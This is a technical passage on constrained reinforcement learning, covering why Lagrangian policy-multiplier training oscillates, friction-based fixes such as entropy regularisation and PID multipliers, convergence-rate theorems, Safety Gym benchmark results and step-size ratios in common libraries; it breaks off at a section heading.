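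The outward drift also occurs in two-player games with finitely many actions. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how multiplicative weights moves towards the boundary of the strategy space, where some action has almost no probability, even when the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for a randomised version, in which the strategies move away from the equilibrium in expectation. Sampling noise therefore does not reliably damp the oscillation.

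### Deploying a mixture policy

For the run in the table, the mixture policy draws one of 50 saved policies and has an expected cost of 0.52. However, 28 of those policies exceed the limit, and five choose A more than 90% of the time. If a factory draws one policy for each robot it ships, about a tenth of the robots will incur nearly twice the permitted cost for as long as they run.

Storage is also a problem. A network with a billion weights at two bytes each takes 2 gigabytes, so the 500 policies of a typical run would fill a terabyte. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners instead deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee for convenience.

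In the bandit, it is easy to average the 50 probabilities and deploy the single policy p = 0.52. In a CMDP with a small table of states, averaging the policies' visit frequencies also gives a single policy to deploy, but a neural network policy has no such table.

### Adding friction

A pendulum comes to rest if there is friction, and the methods with guarantees for the last policy all add something that plays this role. A common choice is entropy regularisation, which pays the agent a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy. In the bandit, the slope of the entropy with respect to p is −θ, so the policy update becomes

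θ′ = η₁(1 − λ − τθ).

Each multiplier now has a unique best policy, θ = (1 − λ)/τ. This breaks the tie at λ = 1, where the best policy is the even mix. H falls at the rate η₁η₂τθ(σ(θ) − ½), which is positive whenever p differs from one half, so the orbits spiral inwards.

With finite steps, the friction must also outweigh the outward growth. Near the optimum, for small steps, it does so when τ is larger than η₂/4. With τ = 0.5 and the table's starting point and step sizes, p peaks at 0.66 and stays within 0.02 of one half from round 23 on.

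The bonus leaves the solution at the optimum in this example only because the optimal policy, an even mix, is also the most random one. In most problems the bonus moves the solution away from the true optimum, so a small error requires a small τ. A small τ requires small multiplier steps, which make training slower. This trade-off largely explains the slow rates in the theorems.

Friction can also act on the multiplier. Adding μλ²/2 to the Lagrangian changes the multiplier's update to λ′ = η₂(σ(θ) − ½ − μλ). Used alone, this term makes the bandit settle at λ = 1 and p = 0.5 + μ, so the final policy exceeds the limit by μ.

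Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, regularise only the multiplier. Their method handles continuous actions and several constraints if the problem satisfies a gradient-domination condition, which roughly means that a policy far from the optimum always has a sizeable gradient. They also prove convergence to the best deterministic policy when the user switches off the policy's randomness after training. This guarantee suits a robot with a throttle, which can drive at half speed. The bandit has no action between A and B, so its only deterministic policy within the limit earns no reward.

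Two other methods do not move the bandit's optimum. The augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that Lu and colleagues adapted to CMDPs in May 2026, subtracts a quadratic penalty on violations. When λ = 1 and p is near the limit, the agent maximises 0.5 − β(p − 0.5)²/2, whose only maximum is at the even mix. The drawback is that the penalty depends on the policy's total cost, so each action's effective reward changes as the policy changes.

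The optimistic gradient method updates each player using a prediction of the other's next move. In the bandit, the policy update uses a multiplier predicted from the latest violation, and the multiplier update uses a predicted policy. These predictions add correction terms that act as friction and vanish at the optimum. To leading order in the step sizes, the corrections reduce H by twice as much as the finite steps increase it. Ding and colleagues use this idea in OPG-PD, and the ReLOAD algorithm, developed at about the same time, is also optimistic.

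### The same bandit in a published experiment

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues compared NPG-PD with their own primal-dual method on a two-armed bandit. Written in terms of costs, the bandit is the problem above with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the optimal multiplier is again 1. They ran NPG-PD for 1,000 rounds with η₁ = 2 ln 2, about 1.39, and η₂ = 2/√1000, about 0.063, and the policies oscillated throughout.

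With the equations above, a run that starts from an even mix and a zero multiplier takes about 160 rounds to complete one cycle. For about 50 of those rounds the agent chooses A almost every time, at more than three times the permitted cost, and for most of the rest it almost never chooses A. The policy becomes this extreme because its step size is 22 times the multiplier's. By the time λ has risen enough to make A unattractive, θ is far above zero and needs many rounds to come back.

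The paper's own method regularises both the policy and the multiplier, with τ = μ = 0.01. Its policy step is so large that the new policy does not depend on earlier ones, so in a bandit a single update gives the exact best response, θ = 100(1 − λ). Only the multiplier still has to converge, and it does so by gradient descent on a smooth convex function. A calculation with the paper's settings shows that λ takes about 150 rounds to get close to 1, after which the remaining error shrinks by about a fifth per round. The policy converges to p ≈ 0.31, and the excess of 0.01 comes from regularising the multiplier.

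One policy update solves the bandit exactly, so the comparison gives little evidence about problems with many states. Lu and colleagues also compared their method with five earlier methods designed for last-iterate convergence, on two grid problems with 21 and 25 states. They tuned every method by grid search and allowed the final policy to exceed the limit by no more than 0.001. Their method converged fastest and did not oscillate.

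Ding and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2023. NPG-PD ended on a policy that violated the constraint. Their regularised method, RPG-PD, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower return, while OPG-PD barely oscillated and reached the highest return of the four methods. The PID Lagrangian, a multiplier rule that also reacts to how fast the violation is changing, was about as steady as OPG-PD but ended with a far lower return. That low return may reflect a lack of tuning, because every method used a step size of 0.1.

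### How many updates the last policy needs

The theorems give the number of policy updates needed to bring both the final policy's constraint violation and its shortfall in return below ε. In a nested method, an inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier before the outer loop changes the multiplier. A single-loop method makes one policy update per multiplier update, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

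Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, analyse a nested method. Without the entropy bonus, the dual function of the bandit is the larger of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2. It has a corner at λ = 1, so its slope is −½ or +½ and does not shrink as λ approaches the optimum. With the bonus, the slope becomes ½ − σ((1 − λ)/τ), which reaches zero smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent on λ can converge. Ying and colleagues prove this smoothness for CMDPs in general and use an accelerated form of gradient descent.

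The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The rates come from the comparison that Lu and colleagues compiled in October 2026.

| Method | Source of friction | Loop | Updates for error ε | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Entropy | Nested | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | Entropy and multiplier | Nested | 1/ε² | 100 |
| The same, with an accurate first policy | Entropy and multiplier | Single | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
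| The same, from any first policy | Entropy and multiplier | Single | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | Entropy and multiplier | Single | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | Quadratic penalty | Nested | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million |

A single loop works only if the multiplier moves slowly enough for the policy to keep up. In the bandit, the target for θ is (1 − λ)/τ, so a change of 0.001 in λ moves the target by 0.1 when τ is 0.01. Lu and colleagues bound this lag for CMDPs in general. From an arbitrary starting policy, one update shrinks the lag by a constant factor, which leads to a requirement of 1/ε⁵. If training first solves the problem accurately for the initial multiplier, each later update roughly squares an error that is already small. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the requirement becomes 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K). The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for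 K = 2, and it approaches 2, the exponent of the nested rate, as K grows.

OPG-PD's number of updates grows only with a power of log(1/ε), more slowly than for any other method in the table, but the constant in front of the logarithm is large enough to offset much of this advantage. For γ = 0.99 and two actions, the theorem permits a step size of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. At such small step sizes, the number of updates scales with the inverse square of the step size, about 6 × 10¹³, times further constants that depend on the problem. The 1/ε² rate that Lu and colleagues list for an earlier version of Montenegro and colleagues' method, for problems with finite tables, also depends on constants that may be unbounded.

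### What the last-iterate theorems still assume

Several of these results need coverage, which means that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. Ying and colleagues assume it directly and note that it holds when every state has a positive starting probability. Safety Gym does not meet this condition, and a robot that starts outside the hazards and stays parked never visits one. OPG-PD requires every state to have a positive starting probability and all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often.

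Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD among the methods that need coverage, whereas Ding and colleagues describe it as needing no such condition on the starting states. The October 2026 theorems of Lu and colleagues do not require coverage.

Those theorems still require the Slater condition and a known margin. The rates in the table also assume exact values for every policy, and the extensions to function approximation require very small approximation errors. The guarantee for the final policy allows a constraint violation of up to ε. For RPG-PD and OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove that violation.

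The step sizes prescribed by the theory remain far from those used in practice. For the nested method with one constraint, Lu and colleagues' analysis limits the multiplier's step size to about 2τ(1 − γ)³, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The discounted violation is at most 100, so the multiplier can rise by no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶ per update. It therefore needs at least 500,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1, while OmniSafe's example run makes 500 updates.

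## Safety Gym: constraint violation and oscillating multipliers during training

The two-action agent oscillates even when given exact rewards and costs. A deep network learns a much harder task from noisy estimates, and its cost can exceed the limit for several reasons at once. OpenAI's 2019 benchmark measured how much PPO-Lagrangian and other algorithms exceeded the limit. A 2020 paper traced much of the excess to the same kind of oscillation.

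### The 2019 benchmark

Ray and colleagues trained three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals, with either sparse or dense obstacles, for 18 tasks in all. Besides hazards, the obstacles included fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

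The cost limit was 25 in every task. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car agents for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000 (about 333 rounds) and the Doggo agents for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000 (about 1,667 rounds). They ran every algorithm with three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand.

They compared PPO with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They tested an unconstrained version of each and a version with a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), builds the cost limit into each policy update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as fractions of the result for unconstrained PPO.

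| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If unconstrained PPO ended at 125 contacts per episode, 100 above the limit, an excess of 0.03 would mean about 3 contacts too many, and CPO's 0.59 would mean 59 too many. Both Lagrangian methods therefore ended near the limit on average, even though they used neither the exact gradients nor the step sizes that the theorems assume.

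The constrained algorithms gave up most of the return to lower their costs. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero to three decimal places, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. A robot that barely attempts its task can easily satisfy a cost limit, so the low final excess on Doggo is weak evidence of the method's quality.

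The table's last column is the benchmark's measure of safety during training. Ray and colleagues chose it because every contact does harm, including those the limit allows. But cautious stretches offset violating ones, as they do in the signed average violation. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady run, so the table cannot show whether the multiplier oscillated.

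### Why CPO did worse than a simple multiplier

The result contradicted earlier work. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO as the first general policy search method for constrained reinforcement learning that was guaranteed to nearly satisfy its constraints at every update. They tested it on a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while a primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update repeatedly overcorrected or undercorrected.

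For a policy with parameters θ, each CPO update looks for the change Δθ that solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθ·HΔθ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the estimated gradients of return and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H is the Fisher information matrix, as in NPG-PD. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. If no change within the trust region can satisfy the cost condition, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. A line search then shortens the step if the sampled estimates still show a violation. CPO also has a multiplier, but it computes a new one for every update instead of accumulating past violations.

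The guarantee allows for the error in these estimates. An exact trust-region update, before the approximations that make it practical, satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, measured against the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is vacuous once ε reaches 0.07.

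CPO constrains a surrogate, which estimates the new policy's cost from states the old policy visited. The 2019 runs kept the surrogate within the limit, so Achiam attributes the violations to the difference between the surrogate and the true cost in a 2021 thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small change in steering can lead a robot into a part of the arena that the old policy seldom visited, and the surrogate does not account for that.

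The Lagrangian methods probably handled similar errors better because the multiplier accumulates past violations. Suppose the true cost after each CPO update is 10 contacts higher than the surrogate predicts. If the cost is 35, CPO picks a step that should reduce it to 25, but the cost stays at 35, and the same thing happens at the next update. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising while the measured cost stayed at 35, until the penalty was large enough to overcome the error.

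Implementation details do not seem to explain the whole failure. The 2019 version of CPO left out a learned predictor of future hazards that Achiam and colleagues had used in 2017, but CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it in the original tests. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three implementations of CPO on four goal and button tasks for the Point and Car robots. All twelve results were above the cost limit, at 1.1 to 3.65 times the permitted value. OpenAI's implementation did worse than Ji's own on all four tasks.

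### Why a run that starts near λ = 0 breaks the limit

The standard multiplier rises only when the measured cost is above the limit. If it starts at λ₀ and ends at λ_T, the total excess must therefore satisfy

Σ_t [Ĵ_C(π_t) − d]₊ ≥ (λ_T − λ₀) / η.

With a learning rate η of 0.01, λ moves from 0 to 1 only after the average excess contacts per episode, summed over rounds, reach at least 100, for example 25 in each of four rounds. Each round of the 2019 benchmark had 30 episodes for Point and Car, so this would mean about 3,000 excess contacts. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would be 30,000. Early violation is therefore part of how the rule reaches the right penalty, even with perfect gradients.

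In SafePO, the Adam optimiser updates the multiplier λ with a learning rate of 0.035. While the cost stays above the limit, Adam raises λ by roughly that amount per update, whether the robot exceeds the limit by 2 contacts or 200. The multiplier therefore takes about 29 updates to rise from near zero to 1.

Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violation. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 for their primal-dual method on the point robot, the robot respected the limit but could earn substantially less reward.

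They also argue that a high starting value may not help for long. In the circle task, the ant roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. A multiplier that started high could have fallen by then, because a slow, clumsy ant seldom leaves the safe zone. The right multiplier can therefore rise mid-run faster than the update can follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that policies may violate the constraint while the multiplier adapts, and that physical systems often need further safeguards.

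### The policy and the multiplier as an oscillator

A slow start explains one period of violation, but many runs cross the limit repeatedly. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks where they used the standard multiplier. They explained this with a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, which treats the policy and the multiplier as a mechanical system.

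Let x be the vector of policy parameters, f(x) the negative of the return and g(x) the cost minus the limit. The goal is to minimise f while keeping g at zero. For very small steps, the two gradient updates become

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g,

λ′ = αg,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. To eliminate λ′, we differentiate the first equation with respect to time. The gradients ∇f and ∇g change as x moves, at rates given by the matrices of second derivatives, ∇²f and ∇²g. This gives

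x″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)x′ − λ′∇g.

Substituting αg for λ′ and writing A for ∇²f + λ∇²g, we get

x″ + Ax′ + αg∇g = 0.

This is the equation of a damped oscillator. The last term acts like a spring that pulls the policy back towards the cost limit with a force that grows with the violation. The middle term acts like friction if A is positive definite, meaning that f + λg curves upwards in every direction. Platt and Barr showed that the system then converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, although it may oscillate on the way.

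The equation also shows why constrained reinforcement learning is prone to oscillation. Return and cost are linear in a policy's visit frequencies, so in those coordinates the second derivatives are zero, A = 0, and nothing damps the oscillation. Entropy regularisation helps because it makes the objective curved. In a neural network's parameters, the curvature can have either sign, and negative curvature amplifies the oscillation.

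For a simple case, suppose A = 0 and the gradient of the cost has a constant length b. The violation y then follows

y″ + αb²y = 0,

so it rises and falls as a sine wave with period 2π/(b√α). If the run begins at the limit with λ too small by Δ, the peak violation is bΔ/√α. A multiplier that learns 100 times faster therefore makes both the period and the peak ten times smaller.

The multiplier lags behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the two-action problem. It is a running total of violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in a run on DoggoButton1, a button-pressing task with sparse obstacles for a four-legged robot.

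### How a proportional term adds friction

Control engineers call a rule that responds to the accumulated error integral control, and the standard multiplier update is an example. Their usual remedy for oscillation is to add a response to the current error, which they call proportional control. For the multiplier, this means

λ′ = αg + βg′.

The rate of change of the violation, g′, is the product ∇g·x′. Putting the new λ′ into the equation for x″ gives

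x″ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)x′ + αg∇g = 0.

The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can only increase the friction. It acts in the direction that changes the cost, which is also the direction of the spring's pull. At the solution the violation stays at zero, so the new term vanishes and does not move the solution.

In the simple case, the equation becomes y″ + βb²y′ + αb²y = 0. With b = 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0, the violation oscillates with a period of 63 time units and never dies down. Raising β to 0.05 makes each peak about a fifth as high as the one before, and raising it to 0.2 removes the oscillation. A much larger β slows the correction. At β = 1, the remaining error takes about 100 time units to shrink by a factor of e.

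The quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian adds the same damping as the proportional term, plus a term that depends on the curvature of the cost and may be negative. Stooke and colleagues prefer the proportional term because it avoids this complication and leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

### The PID rule, line by line

The PID Lagrangian also includes a derivative term, which responds to rising cost. The name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The user chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and the running total I starts at zero. After each batch of episodes, the program performs these steps:

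1. **Measure the violation.** Δ = J_C − d.
2. **Measure any increase in cost.** D = max(0, J_C − J_prev), where J_prev is the cost in the previous round. Falling cost counts as zero, so this term never weakens the penalty.
3. **Update the running total.** I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. **Set the multiplier.** λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).
5. **Store the cost.** J_prev ← J_C.

With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the standard multiplier update with learning rate K_I. The table applies the rule to an invented series of costs, with a limit of 25 and a previous cost of 20. The gains are K_P = 0.02, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.02.

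| Round | Cost | Proportional part | Integral part | Derivative part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |

The standard method uses only the integral part, which peaks in round 4, when the cost has almost returned to the limit. The full multiplier peaks in round 2, at the same time as the cost, and then falls with it.

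PID control still needs the integral term. Once the cost has settled at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so K_I I alone must equal the optimal multiplier λ*. The integral I can grow only through violations, so even with PID control, a run that starts with I at zero and settles at the limit must accumulate an excess of at least λ*/K_I. PID control can spread that excess over many small violations and prevent the repeated swings that would add to it.

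### Testing the rule on robots

Stooke and colleagues added the rule to PPO, using a network with a memory component, and compared it with the standard multiplier in the same code in Safety Gym. On DoggoButton1, they trained the robot at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, cost and return oscillated. Setting K_P to 1 removed the oscillation and kept the return high. These limits are two to eight times the 2019 benchmark's limit of 25, so we can't conclude from the good returns that Doggo can do the task under the original limit.

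One experiment varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, the goal task with dense obstacles, at a limit of 50. As K_I increased, the oscillations became faster and smaller, as the oscillator equation predicts, and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell. This benefit of a fast multiplier conflicts with some newer analysis of step sizes.

With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations were no larger than the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. A user could therefore choose K_I from a range of about three orders of magnitude. No setting of the standard method combined such high returns with such low violation.

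Results on DoggoButton1 suggest why fast multipliers reduced the return. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, the weight on cost in the policy update, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between values near 0 and near 1. In some rounds the policy learned almost only to earn reward, and in others almost only to avoid cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the robot could learn about reward in every round.

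Unlike Ray and colleagues, they also measured cumulative violation, averaging four runs per setting on DoggoGoal2, DoggoButton1, PointGoal1 and CarButton1. Proportional control reduced cumulative violation on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

The derivative term removed the initial overshoot on DoggoButton1, with or without proportional control, and made the cost rise more slowly near the limit. The oscillator equation partly explains this. In the simple case, a derivative term of strength κ acts like extra mass, dividing the peak violation by √(1 + κb²) and lengthening the period by the same factor. It does not damp the oscillation, though. Stooke and colleagues also warn that it can make training unstable.

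Their last experiment tested the effect of reward scale. If all rewards are ten times larger, the best policy is the same but the optimal multiplier is ten times larger. With unchanged gains, training behaves as if every gain were ten times smaller. To correct for this, they multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. They tested the correction on PointGoal1 with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs were nearly identical with the correction but differed greatly without it.

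All these results come from the team that proposed the rule and tuned its gains by hand. Retests in 2025 and 2026 found that the benefit depends on careful tuning.

### Which tasks oscillate most

Later benchmarks suggest that the kind of task matters. Ji and colleagues extended Safety Gym and tested 16 algorithms, including multi-agent methods. In their velocity tasks, a robot runs forward under a speed limit, without the random layouts of the navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the velocity tasks was 98% lower than unconstrained PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. All the constrained algorithms kept their average cost across these tasks within the limit and earned similar rewards.

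In the navigation tasks, by contrast, costs oscillated strongly and the algorithms' results differed widely. Ji and colleagues link the oscillation to the randomness of the tasks, but the two groups of tasks also differ in their robots and in what counts as a cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. During training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the cost limit.

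Ji and colleagues also report that the PID version spent less time far above the limit during training than PPO-Lagrangian, at a similar reward. But this steadier training evidently did not guarantee a final policy within the limit. On the 20 navigation tasks in their table of final results, the PID version's cost exceeded the limit on 11 and PPO-Lagrangian's on 6.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares algorithms on four tasks with five random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian had large swings in cost, which the page attributes to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. The PID version markedly reduced the largest violations. But the plots omit data more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may leave out some of the worst episodes.

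PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version remain standard baselines. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes both and keeps the limit of 25, but it reports only the final policy's cost, averaged over 128 episodes. This average cannot show oscillation earlier in training.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in November, proposes another multiplier rule. Its evaluation measures how much the multiplier changes, how often and how far the cost exceeds the limit, and how often the cost crosses the limit. The rule caps the multiplier at 10 and takes 1.5% more computing time than PPO-Lagrangian on a velocity task.

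### Noise and changing curvature

The oscillator equation correctly predicts the quarter-cycle lag, the effect of the integral gain on the swings and the damping effect of the proportional term. It does not predict the loss of return at high gains, because it uses the exact cost of each policy, while a training program must estimate that cost from a batch of episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40 contacts, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, more than a quarter of the usual limit. A fast multiplier responds to these random errors as if the policy had changed.

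Proportional control also passes noise on to the multiplier, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed its input. They gave each new measurement a weight of 5% and the previous smoothed value a weight of 95%. If the errors in different rounds are independent, this makes them about six times smaller. But the multiplier then responds to real changes over roughly 20 rounds, which weakens the damping of fast oscillations. They smoothed the derivative term too, and compared costs 15 rounds apart. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documents settings for the same smoothing and delay, and for an upper limit on the penalty.

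The worked examples above also hold the curvature A and the slope b constant, but both change as a network learns. When the ant in the circle task learned to run, a small change in its policy's parameters could suddenly have a much larger effect on its cost. In the simple case, the proportional gain that just prevents oscillation is 2√α/b, so a gain that suits a slow robot may be wrong once it speeds up. The formula is also of limited use for choosing gains in advance, since b is unknown before training.

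## Step sizes: the multiplier is slow in the proofs and fast in the code

The integral gain that Stooke and colleagues varied in 2020 is the multiplier's step size. Whether a value is large depends on how fast the policy learns, so it helps to look at the timescale ratio r, the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. Many convergence proofs require r to be small or to shrink to zero during training. The default settings in OmniSafe, SafePO and OpenAI's Safety Gym code put r above 100.

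### The argument for a slow multiplier

If the multiplier changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt fully to each value, the policy trains as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a nearly constant penalty on cost. Each multiplier update then uses the cost of a policy that has already settled, which avoids the lag that causes oscillation. The multiplier rises when that cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

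Vivek Borkar used this two-timescale argument in 2005 to prove that a constrained learning method with a lookup table converges. Shalabh Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan extended it to function approximation in 2012. In both methods, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) points out that the underlying theorem only requires the speeds to differ, and that Borkar noted that the policy and the multiplier could swap places in this order.

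Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the argument to policies such as neural networks. Their method, RCPO, has step sizes η₁(k) for the policy and η₂(k) for the multiplier that change with the round k. The theorem sets three conditions:

- Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum, so training can cover any distance.
- The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so random errors average out.
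- The ratio η₂(k)/η₁(k) tends to zero, so the price becomes more and more nearly constant on the policy's timescale.

Step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier meet all three. The multiplier's step is then 0.025 times the policy's after 10,000 rounds and 0.0016 times after 10 million. The theorem guarantees that training converges, but possibly only to a local optimum, and it gives no rate. To show that the final policy satisfies the limit, Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the expected cost satisfies it.

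Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, added a convergence rate. Their step sizes after t samples are proportional to 1/t^0.4 for the critic, 1/t^0.6 for the policy and 1/t for the multiplier. With these exponents, the main error terms shrink as 1/t^0.4, up to logarithmic factors, so it takes about 1/ε^2.5 samples to get within ε of a fixed error caused by the critic's limited accuracy.

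The error in this theorem is the squared length of the Lagrangian's gradient with respect to the policy. When it is zero, no small change to the policy improves the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, but the policy may still break the cost limit. The methods respected the limit in tests on three Safety Gym tasks, but their average reward was slightly negative on every task, so the robots had probably learned little. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) continues this line of theory with another three-timescale method for constrained problems.

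A slow multiplier does not help if the policy has no stable resting point near the optimum. The two-action problem has no such point, and NPG-PD oscillated throughout Lu and colleagues' test even though r was only about 0.045.

### Ratios in theorems and in software

For four actions, γ = 0.99 and 10,000 rounds, Ding and colleagues prescribe η₁ = 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77 and η₂ = 2 × 0.01/100 = 0.0002. The ratio r is therefore about 0.00007.

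Some deep learning code also uses a slow multiplier. Tessler and colleagues used one when they trained six simulated robots under a limit on average motor torque. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses one in its toolkit, SafeRL-Kit. The last three rows of the table give the defaults that Baelde read from the code repositories in August 2026.

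| Method or code | Policy step size | Multiplier step size | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, example above | 2.77 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |
| RCPO, robot tasks | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 |
| SafeRL-Kit | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.033 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| SafePO | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| OpenAI's Safety Gym code | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |

Tessler and colleagues also let the multiplier's step size decay, "in order to avoid oscillations". The decay factor was 1 − 10⁻⁹, which lowers the step size by only 0.1% over a million updates, so in practice r stayed constant instead of tending to zero. The final policies respected the 25% torque limit on three robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. The limit was fairly easy to meet, since without a penalty the robots used between 25% and 38%.

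### What the raw ratio leaves out

The value of r depends on the units of cost. An episode with 50 contacts in 1,000 steps has a cost of 50 per episode or 0.05 per step. Switching from cost per episode to cost per step makes every violation 1,000 times smaller and the optimal multiplier 1,000 times larger. With plain gradient updates and an unchanged step size, the multiplier then takes a million times as many rounds to cover the same fraction of the distance to its optimum.

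Even within NPG-PD, r depends on how we define a step. The natural gradient divides the policy's step size by 1 − γ before applying it to the advantages. If we count that factor as part of the step, r falls from 0.00007 to 0.0000007.

The Adam optimiser rescales each step according to recent gradients, which removes much of the dependence on units. At SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, an excess of 25 contacts would raise λ by 0.875 in a plain gradient step but by only about 0.035 in an Adam step, so the multiplier moves much more slowly with Adam.

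PPO-Lagrangian also updates the multiplier only once per round but takes many policy steps on the same data, so Baelde calls the tabulated ratios upper bounds. With 20,000 samples per round and SafePO's minibatches of 64, one pass through the data takes 313 policy steps. Dividing the ratio of 117 by 313 gives 0.37, and further passes would lower it more. Baelde maintains that the multiplier is still faster, but that is doubtful given this count.

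The raw ratios can be misleading because they don't account for how often each library updates its multiplier. The ratios for SafeRL-Kit and SafePO differ by a factor of about 3,500. If SafeRL-Kit updates its multiplier after every environment step, an excess of 1 in predicted cost raises λ by 0.2 over 20,000 steps. SafePO makes one update in that time and raises λ by about 0.035.

### Why users want a fast multiplier

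A slow multiplier lets the policy violate its constraint for a long time. Suppose a robot's discounted cost is 2.5 above its limit, which means 50 per episode instead of 25 if contacts are evenly spread. With the NPG-PD step size of 0.0002, λ rises by 0.0005 per round and takes 2,000 rounds to reach 1. OmniSafe's example run has 500 rounds. SafePO's multiplier rises by the same amount in about 29 rounds.

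Speed also matters when the environment changes. Baelde's motivating example is an advertising agent that bids for space on web pages and must spend a set budget each day. Traffic, competition and the chance of a sale all vary between night and evening. The right multiplier varies with them, so a multiplier that takes weeks to adjust cannot track these changes.

### When the loop oscillates

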